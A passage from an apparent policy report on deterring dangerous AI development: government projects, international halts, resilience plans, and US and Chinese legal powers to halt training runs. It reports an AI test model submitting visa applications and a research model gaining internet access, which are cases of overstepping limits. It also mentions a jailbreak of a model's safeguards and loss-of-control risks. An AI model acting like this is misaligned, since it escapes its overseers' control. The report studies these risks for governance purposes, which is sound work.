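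They also doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected the full range of responses on the ladder. This argument is more convincing, because a government that tolerates damage to one company may still fear wider hostilities. But it relies on threats against targets outside the AI industry. Abecassis expects that MAIM would not be strong enough without such threats, and he considers them far more dangerous than a threat to disable only the project.

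## The case for government control, agreement or resilience instead

If a foreign threat against Washington does little to change what OpenAI or Anthropic trains next, governments could take charge of the projects themselves, or agree on limits with each other and impose them on AI companies by law. Several RAND researchers would instead make AI development and society harder to disrupt, so that neither side gains much from an attack. Supporters of all three approaches doubt that threats of sabotage alone can govern AI built by private companies.

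### Putting the government in charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument for a state project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, and he predicted the US government would be running a project to build it by 2027 or 2028, probably with the leading companies as partners or contractors. As of December 2026, private companies still run the leading American projects.

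The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, took up the idea in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would offer long contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The commission did not propose nationalising the companies. The government would become a very large customer, but a customer can usually only cancel its own order and can't stop a company from doing the same research with money from elsewhere.

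The government would mainly add authority rather than money. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that would be about $150 billion, which is less than Amazon alone has committed to its infrastructure in 2026. The government could add authority by degrees. It might help companies with security, back one favoured developer, or merge all frontier work into a single project. In their 2024 work on "soft nationalization", Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government could meet its security goals through regulation and similar measures at less cost than a full takeover.

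A government project is attractive for sabotage deterrence because the officials who receive a threat would notice early interference themselves and could stop the work. If the government had also absorbed or closed the other developers, a rival would have only one project to disable.

But that last advantage belongs to the rival. A government that wanted to win a race would avoid giving its opponent a single target. Both Aschenbrenner and the commission wanted the United States to win, so greater accountability to Beijing would be a side effect of their plans.

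The main objection, as Hendrycks's warning against a Manhattan Project suggested, is that a state project looks more like a bid for dominance than a company's does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists a Russian threat of nuclear war over an attempted recursion as one way such a project could fail. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND writes that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could effectively control and use AGI built by a private American laboratory. A government takeover would remove that doubt, which is one of their reasons to be patient.

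A government could in principle take over AI companies in order to slow development, and a rival might welcome that. But Mueller warns that foreign audiences tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and believe actions over words. A government that gathered all the country's AI researchers and chips would have trouble proving that it meant to slow down. Closely supervising private firms would probably provoke rivals less, and it could still give officials the knowledge and authority needed for deterrence.

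Some partial measures would provide neither. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and that Anthropic was staying out. Owning some shares doesn't let officials halt a training run. But it would give Beijing grounds for calling the company a state project, and Washington would lose its share of the profits if it ordered the company to stop.

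Since then, arguments over public ownership have had little to do with deterrence. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a few oligarchs should not control a technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describing such demands as a regular feature of technological revolutions.

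### Limits that governments impose on their own companies

The MIRI researchers behind *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would rather have an agreement. They want countries to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They would then use it for a worldwide halt, which might last decades, until researchers had good reason to think that progress could safely resume. They compare this course with three others:

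| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of the researchers, who favour a halt. The table implies that moving from today's private development to threats of sabotage would reduce the risks of misuse and loss of control but increase the risk of war. Anyone who thinks loss of control is unlikely might reasonably prefer to leave things as they are.

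An agreement would have to address commercial incentives as well as the ambitions of states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that even if the United States and China could convince each other that neither sought a decisive advantage, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. Companies would still want to sell better products, so each government would have to implement the agreement through licences, inspections or bans. Law has an advantage over threats here, because every company would know that its competitors, including foreign ones, were under the same limit.

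Private ownership makes some of the measures harder. The MIRI researchers want to lengthen the breakout time, which is the time a country would need to move secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. One way is to dismantle data centres and chip factories, and they compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries scrapped existing warships. Governments owned those ships, but Amazon and Oracle own the data centres, so a government would have to compensate them or force them to accept the loss. If AI systems can already automate research, breakout times might be short even with few computers, and companies might have to delete their best models. The researchers admit that the deletion would be difficult to verify.

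Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control suits AI badly, because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" that would include leading firms as well as leading states. Its members would make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Firms would join to earn higher prices from governments and to avoid losing valuable markets. These are realistic reasons why a company might cooperate, but the cartel would do little about an intelligence recursion, because a company that automates its research to improve a chatbot is running a civilian project.

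The main objection to any agreement is that somebody will break it. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) accepts that the temptation would be enormous and proposes that countries and companies publicly agree to punish defectors by more than they gained. Under his proposal, the superintelligence itself would do the punishing. If its training data included a widely supported norm against treachery, a well-disposed system might refuse to reward people who broke an agreement by building it, or might penalise them. Defectors would also have been foolish to build a system that was not well disposed.

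Manheim's proposal would reach a company's leaders directly, whatever their government does, which is an unusual advantage. But it would have little influence on a developer who expects the system to obey its owner. Manheim thinks such a system would be untrustworthy and self-defeating for its creators, and he hopes most people would see this. He claims only that his proposal would have a marginal effect on incentives.

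His principle that the punishment should exceed the gain also holds when states or courts do the punishing. Suppose a company would earn $100 billion from a secret recursion and keep the money even if caught, and regulators had a 50% chance of catching it. A $100 billion fine would cost the company only $50 billion on average, so cheating would still be profitable. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $200 billion, which few companies could afford. The fine would also come too late if the recursion gave the company, or its home government, the power to ignore it.

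Regulators would therefore have to stop a forbidden project before it succeeded, and sabotage could be a last resort if they failed. A state that disabled a project after a clear breach would have a much better claim to legitimacy than one that attacked a lawful business. But a state that wants sabotage available has to keep ways into the other side's networks, and their discovery could destroy the trust the agreement depends on. Of the alternatives to threats, an agreement gives companies the best reason to stop together, but it also requires the most from governments that do not trust each other.

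### Making an attack achieve less

Frelinger and Mueller call their alternative AGI Rideout. They want the United States to get through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would do this by making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from inside the nuclear laboratories, reach a similar conclusion about weapons. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, they argue that the defences now planned cannot preserve American security without entirely new elements.

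Mazarr proposes a closely related plan that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, monitor it closely, and keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, including dispersing and concealing parts of the AI industry and preparing hospitals, utilities and other services to run when systems fail. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

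Both plans assume that fear of losing the race is itself dangerous. RAND's *Infinite Potential* provides some support for this. It describes an exercise in which participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before any American firm. Their beliefs about how much China would gain by being first influenced how seriously they considered responses that could destabilise relations between the two countries. If resilience convinced leaders that their country could survive coming second, they would have less reason to attack the leading company.

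Resilience also demands less of companies than the other alternatives do, since none would have to abandon a recursion. But they would have to pay for duplicate facilities, tighter security and spare capacity. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects a powerful private sector to resist these sacrifices unless someone convinces it of the need. RAND has published a more hopeful argument that managing damaging AI incidents well could give a firm a commercial advantage if such incidents become common. Mueller also wants leaders to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do to a rival, but companies have strong reasons to exaggerate it because doing so attracts investment.

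The main objection to hardening is that a rival may see it as preparation for a dash to superintelligence. MAIM's proponents advise against hardening for this reason, and the MIRI researchers want to explore agreements that rule out hardened projects in advance. Mueller concedes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He replies that most protective measures add little offensive power, and that some, such as better ways to identify an attacker, have hardly any drawback. He also doubts that the United States could make itself as exposed as MAIM requires, because its AI industry is large and redundant and the government would need several private companies to cooperate.

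His reply is convincing for hospitals and power grids, and for a company that rents from several cloud suppliers, but less so for a data centre in a bunker. Even with reassurance, whatever protects an AI company from unjustified sabotage also protects it when it is about to lose control of a system. Rideout is therefore most attractive if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually. If a recursion could get there in weeks, a resilient industry would be harder to stop when that was most urgent.

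Governments can combine these courses. A plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP) includes research on verification, a data centre that outsiders could fully verify, investment in resilience, and a longer American lead in AI. This combination could give the United States more time to negotiate, but China might take the longer lead as a sign that the United States did not intend to negotiate.

### Four disputed questions

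Proponents of MAIM, their critics and supporters of these alternatives disagree most about whether a government can restrain its own AI companies. If a government can't, an agreement fails, and so does a threat meant to make Washington issue an order to its companies. Supporters of a state project tend to think that weaker government powers would not be enough. Direct sabotage doesn't require any authority over the companies, and Rideout requires only enough to make them pay for protection.

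They also differ over whether a rival would hold a state responsible for its companies. If Beijing already sees OpenAI as an arm of the US government, nationalising it would provoke Beijing little further, and American officials have good reason to supervise the company closely. If Beijing sees OpenAI as an ordinary business, the company is safer from attack, but a threat to punish Washington for the company's conduct is harder to justify. The answer under international law may differ from the strategists' answer.

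Threats of sabotage also depend on what a rival can observe. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states can learn enough through espionage to know which projects to threaten, while Mazarr doubts that their intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. An agreement could give inspectors access that spies cannot get. Resilience depends least on good information about a particular project, because it limits the damage from an attack whatever prompted it.

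The last dispute is about incentives. Hendrycks thinks competition largely determines how AI companies behave. If that is right, a threat will change their plans only by changing what is profitable. Mueller expects firms to resist costly protection, and Manheim hopes the prospect of later punishment will make company leaders hesitate. Investors, cloud companies and customers will also respond to a threat. They might withdraw from a project that a foreign state had singled out, or pay to defend it.

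## Whether governments can restrain their own AI companies

Triadic coercion depends on a home government having the legal power to halt a training run and the political will to use it. Officials must also be able to make sure that the run has stopped and give the rival some reason to believe that it has.

A government can have some of these powers and lack others. In June 2026, an order from Washington led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users worldwide within hours. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that explicitly created no licensing requirement for developers. But Anthropic had already released those models, whereas an intelligence recursion would happen inside a company before any release. Most of the powers either government has used on AI so far apply when a model is released or exported.

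### What American law allows

No federal statute expressly lets an official halt a training run because it is dangerous. A president who wanted to stop one would have to stretch a law that Congress passed for another purpose.

The law usually proposed for restraining AI companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make a company fill defence orders before its other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government could claim so much of a cloud company's capacity that too little was left for a training run, though this would be an expensive way to stop it. The president could also assign AI chips to defence work. But to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without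 serious disruption. Congress wrote the Act to get things made, so a judge might well question whether leaving chips idle serves a defence need.

The Act is probably more useful for requiring the kind of reporting Hendrycks wanted to restore. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 computing operations. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but he or a successor could restore the requirement without new legislation.

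Emergency economic powers are even less suited to the problem. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could use it to cut off a company's foreign investors or suppliers. An American firm training a model in the United States is not obviously a foreign threat, although a president might argue that the danger of a foreign attack makes it one. The Act also exempts information and informational materials. In 2020 judges relied on that exemption to block Trump's order against the video app TikTok, even though the app had a Chinese owner.

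A president could also act first and defend the action in court later. Harry Truman did so in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after the seizure that it was unlawful because Congress had not authorised it.

### The June order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. After officials learned of this, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June that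 required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown that evening. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to its most capable models.

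The legal basis was thin. Commerce often sends exporters private letters requiring a licence, typically to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for a letter that covered every foreigner in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Commerce had also concluded, in three advisory opinions since 2009, that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

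Anthropic objected to the process but obeyed. Violating export controls can be a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, which gives executives a strong reason to comply first and argue later. Informal pressure also worked. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Mayer Brown describes a second developer, apparently OpenAI, agreeing to such a request on 26 June.

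The episode shows that the US government can act very quickly against a released model, but it is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a training run. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and a company that trains a model for its own American staff exports nothing. A similar letter could still disrupt research by blocking foreign researchers' access to the model, which would hurt any leading developer that employs many of them. But in an intelligence recursion, AI systems would do the research, so the company could manage with far fewer people.

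The government also depended on a private American company for its information. Mayer Brown cites reports that the company took its concerns to senior officials. The government might get no such tip about a recursion, because outside researchers can't test an unreleased model.

### Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon what it wanted

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. It dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to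 keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without restrictions.

These threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused to comply. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with it.

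Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic was far more dangerous to the company than losing the Pentagon's business. Anthropic's main defence agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company's revenue was reaching that amount in little more than a day. But Amazon and Google, which rent computers to Anthropic, also sell to the military. Had Hegseth enforced the ban literally, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost the computers it needs for training.

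The courts disagreed about how far the government could go. By 8 April a California judge had blocked the wider ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). That day an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law. The appeals judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of interfering with military procurement "during an active military conflict", as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk.

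In August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with it. A month later the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could therefore keep Anthropic's models out of defence work.

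After seven months of pressure, Anthropic was still contesting the government's measures. But Hegseth wanted the company to allow more uses of its models, and it resisted partly on safety grounds. An order to halt a dangerous training run would require something Anthropic says it values. The form of the pressure probably mattered too. In February the government threatened to stop doing business with the company, but in June it imposed a legal requirement on the product itself, and Anthropic complied within hours.

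The dispute has also made later orders harder to interpret. In June, Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of it. A company that suspects political punishment is more likely to challenge an order to halt in court. Beijing might attribute the halt to the domestic dispute rather than to its own threats.

### How willing Washington is to intervene

The Trump administration says publicly that it would rather not regulate AI. Technology executives were due at the White House on 21 May to watch Trump sign an order on advanced AI, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). On 2 June he signed a version of the order without a ceremony.

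Under that order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to require a licence for developing or releasing a model. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models because that would be government overreach. Even a compulsory version would come too late to stop a recursion, because the government would get access only in the 30 days before a planned release.

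On 29 September Trump signed another order, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave officials no new power over companies, but it could confuse foreign governments, because American officials now use the same term for ordinary chatbots and for the technology that MAIM is meant to deter.

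The same day, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign it.

In October the administration took a firmer tone. A State Department spokesman said a test model at Anthropic had submitted visa applications, and the president's new AI task force told companies to report and fix such behaviour at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this "a rare effort" to exert more power over the companies. The task force warned that it would not tolerate late notification. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force gave itself 120 days to decide how the government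 should handle AI, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company will set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January, each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, according to *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts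 six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026).

None of these commitments limits automated AI research. They could still help with a later halt, because a company with an internal safety team and an outside auditor has people who could tell officials what it is training. The government currently has no regular way to find out.

China's threat of sabotage would be more likely to sway the US government if China offered to limit Chinese AI in return, because the offer would address Trump's stated worry about losing the lead.

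### How much control Beijing has

Many people in the American debate assume that Beijing can tell Chinese companies what to do, and its legal powers are broad. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The National Security Law of 2015 allows the state to review key technologies and other activities that may affect national security. A company would have little chance of getting a judge to suspend an order, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and the law on suits against the government excludes acts of state, such as those concerning defence and foreign affairs.

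China's rules specifically for AI are narrower. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public in China. A recursion run inside a company would therefore fall outside them, and outside the American review scheme too. Officials could still use their security powers against it, but they would not learn of it through registration.

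The party also has influence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate one. A party branch might learn of a dangerous project early, or it might spend its time on study sessions and staff matters. Outsiders have little evidence about which is more common at AI companies.

Some cases support the common view. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The chip order is closer to stopping a training run, because it denied companies computing power they wanted.

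Other Chinese companies have acted against the government's wishes. The ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in June 2021 after regulators had suggested a delay, according to the Wall Street Journal. Beijing had failed to prevent the sale, but it removed Didi's app from stores within days and fined the company about $1.2 billion a year later. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with official encouragement. The Financial Times reported that it went back to Nvidia chips for training when the attempt failed. DeepSeek put a working product ahead of the government's wish for self-reliance, apparently without punishment.

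Open-weight models are a harder test of whether governments can restrain their companies. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and run the model. Chinese firms have done this with some of their best models, often to win users abroad. Beijing has mostly welcomed the results, so a release is not evidence that a company defied the government, though officials may not have planned it either.

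The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 would leave companies a good deal of freedom. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

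Chinese companies made different choices that autumn about whether to release their models' weights. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. It had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max model in mid-November and kept the weights private. In early December The News International reported that DeepSeek was setting limits on its open-source models as safety fears grew. These differences suggest that Beijing is not dictating release policy. The companies seem to be making their own decisions within limits that officials could tighten.

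Beijing can probably stop almost any project that its leaders know about and want to stop. But they may not know about every project, and they may not want to stop one that seemed likely to put China ahead of the United States. The October draft, like the American controls, concerns what leaves the country, so it would not cover a recursion that a company ran in a data centre in Hangzhou without exporting anything.

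### How long a halt would take

OpenAI has shown how quickly a willing company can stop work on its models. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that its frontier training now has no live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

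OpenAI, a leading developer, made a real sacrifice by giving up 11 days of work on its best models. But it chose the reason for the pause and when it ended. Nothing obliged its competitors to stop as well, so OpenAI would have lost ground to them during a much longer pause. OpenAI also owns the halt system, so a government would have to persuade or compel the company to use it. Stopping a model's output doesn't delete the model, so the company can resume the work later.

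Governments and courts work much more slowly than OpenAI's halt system:

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system stops a job's output after a halt order | 35 seconds |
| Anthropic switches off two models after Commerce's letter | Less than a day |
| Commerce lifts its controls on those models | 18 days |
| A judge blocks the wider federal ban on Anthropic | At most 40 days |
| The Supreme Court rules against Truman's steel seizure | 55 days |
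| The White House and six companies add deadlines to their accord | 65 days |
| The California court gives its final judgment for Anthropic | 6 months |

Suppose that on 1 March Beijing gives Washington convincing evidence that an American company has just begun a three-week recursion. If officials seek a voluntary agreement and need 65 days, as they did to add deadlines to the accord, they will finish on 5 May, about six weeks after the recursion ends on 22 March.

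If officials act as quickly as they did in June, when Commerce's letter came three days after the models' release, the company stops on 4 March. But it can sue, and if a judge suspends the order 40 days later, it can restart on 13 April and finish the remaining 18 days of work on 1 May. The order would have given Washington about six weeks to settle with Beijing, persuade the company or get a new law through Congress.

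The example is a harsh test of voluntary agreements, since nobody treated the September accord as an emergency. It may also overstate the risk from the courts. The appeals judges in Washington deferred to the Pentagon because of a military conflict, and judges might well do the same if a training run led to a credible threat of war. If a recursion took a year, even slow procedures might be fast enough. In all these cases, the company could stop within minutes, and nearly all the delay would come from finding out about the project, deciding to act and defending the decision.

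Washington could also order Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle to cut off a customer that refused to stop, if it had the authority. This would work against companies that rent their computers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not against Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which own theirs.

### Promises each government could keep

The United States could credibly promise to withdraw a released model or delay a new one. It withdrew one in June and apparently got another delayed by asking. A rival could check such a promise by trying to use the model. The promise is valuable if the danger is that foreigners will use a released model for cyberattacks, but it does little for a rival that fears what a company is building in private.

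A president could also promise to halt a named training run for a few weeks, though he would be taking a legal risk. The promise would be more believable if the company publicly agreed to stop, because it would then be unlikely to sue. Commerce's letter in June was private until Anthropic disclosed it. A halt to internal training would be even harder to notice, so officials would need the company's cooperation to convince anyone abroad.

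A US president cannot now credibly promise that American companies will never begin a recursion. The president has no clear legal power to forbid one and no reliable way to detect one, and a successor could reverse the policy as easily as Trump reversed Biden's. Congress could provide the power and the information by requiring licences and inspections for the largest training runs. Some companies might not resist. Anthropic, for example, wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

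China's leaders could more credibly promise to halt a named project and keep it halted, since no judge is likely to restart it. They would have more trouble proving that they had kept their word. If an American company quietly resumed forbidden work, a lawsuit, a share prospectus or a disgruntled employee might reveal it. American officials could not count on such sources to expose a Chinese company. Beijing could also promise to stop its companies from publishing new model weights, and outsiders would notice if one did, but it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

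A ban on recursion would require the United States to pass new laws and China to let outsiders see far more of its industry. Until then, a Chinese threat against the United States would be most likely to work if China demanded a short halt to one identified project and the company was willing to confirm publicly that it had stopped.

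## Whether international law makes a state answerable for its AI companies

A rival that threatens Washington over a company's project will win more support abroad if it can show that the United States has broken international law. The rival could argue that the company's conduct counts as an act of the United States, which lawyers call legal attribution. (Strategists also use "attribution" to mean finding out who carried out an attack.) Or it could accept that the conduct was private and argue that the United States breached its duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under its authority from seriously harming other states.

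Most of the rules on attribution come from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for conduct only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes.

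### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state answers for what its own organs do, from the army down to a town council. It does not normally answer for what private people and companies do, even if they are its citizens or are based there. A training run at OpenAI is therefore not an act of the United States just because OpenAI is American. Three exceptions in the 2001 Articles could apply to an AI company.

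Article 5 covers what the International Law Commission calls "a narrow category": bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state answers for how the company uses those powers, but not for how it sells tickets. If Congress authorized an AI company to screen travellers at the border, the screening would count as conduct of the United States, but the company's research would not. Selling models to the Pentagon doesn't bring a company under Article 5, because a supplier exercises no governmental authority.

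Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the leading case, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, over the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed and equipped. In 1986 the court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for their abuses in general. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened, and showing that the contras depended heavily on American money was not enough.

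In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces, meaning that it helped plan and supervise their operations as well as paying and equipping them. The Commission points out that the tribunal was judging an individual's guilt, not a state's responsibility. The ICJ kept to effective control in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Even the looser test would do little to make a state answerable for an AI company, because the tribunal meant it for armed forces and groups organised like them.

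Owning a company does not make a state responsible for everything the company does. After Iran's revolution, a state-owned oil company seized foreign property, and a tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. On that reasoning, the Chinese state fund's small stake in DeepSeek doesn't make DeepSeek's research an act of China. Beijing's broad legal powers over companies don't either, unless it uses them to direct the research.

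Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later adopts as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held Iran responsible for the initial seizure only because it had failed to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the militants' conduct became Iran's. Praise alone is usually not enough. A president who congratulated a company on starting an intelligence recursion would not make the recursion an act of the United States. It might become one if the president took charge of the results and ordered the work to continue.

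Even if a rival could prove that the conduct was attributable to the United States, it would still have to show which obligation that conduct breached. No general rule forbids a state to automate AI research, even if the Pentagon's own staff do the work. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ said that international law does not limit how heavily a state may arm itself, apart from limits the state has accepted. A government takeover of the AI companies would therefore make the United States answerable for more conduct without making any of that conduct illegal.

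### Failing to restrain a company

Due diligence is a more promising argument for a rival state, because the breach is the government's own failure to act. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged land across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, although the smelter was privately owned and run, and set up a system to control its emissions. The tribunal said that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. However, the damage in this case was measurable, and Canada had agreed to the arbitration.

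The Corfu Channel case began when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it found that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The court inferred this knowledge from the circumstances, since a foreign victim can seldom get direct proof, though it said that a state's control over its territory doesn't prove that it knows everything that happens there. A state that accused Washington of ignoring a dangerous training run would need the same kind of inference.

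An older dispute resembles the AI case more closely. In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederate side in the American Civil War. American diplomats repeatedly warned the British government, but it hesitated until the ship had sailed. The *Alabama* captured or destroyed more than sixty vessels. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage the *Alabama* and other Confederate ships had caused. They rejected the argument that British law had given the government too little power to act.

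The International Law Commission cites the *Alabama* award in support of a general rule that a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of international law. The lack of an American statute for halting a dangerous training run would therefore be a poor defence. But the precedent is limited because Britain had agreed by treaty to the standard of diligence that the arbitrators applied, and the United States has accepted no such standard for AI.

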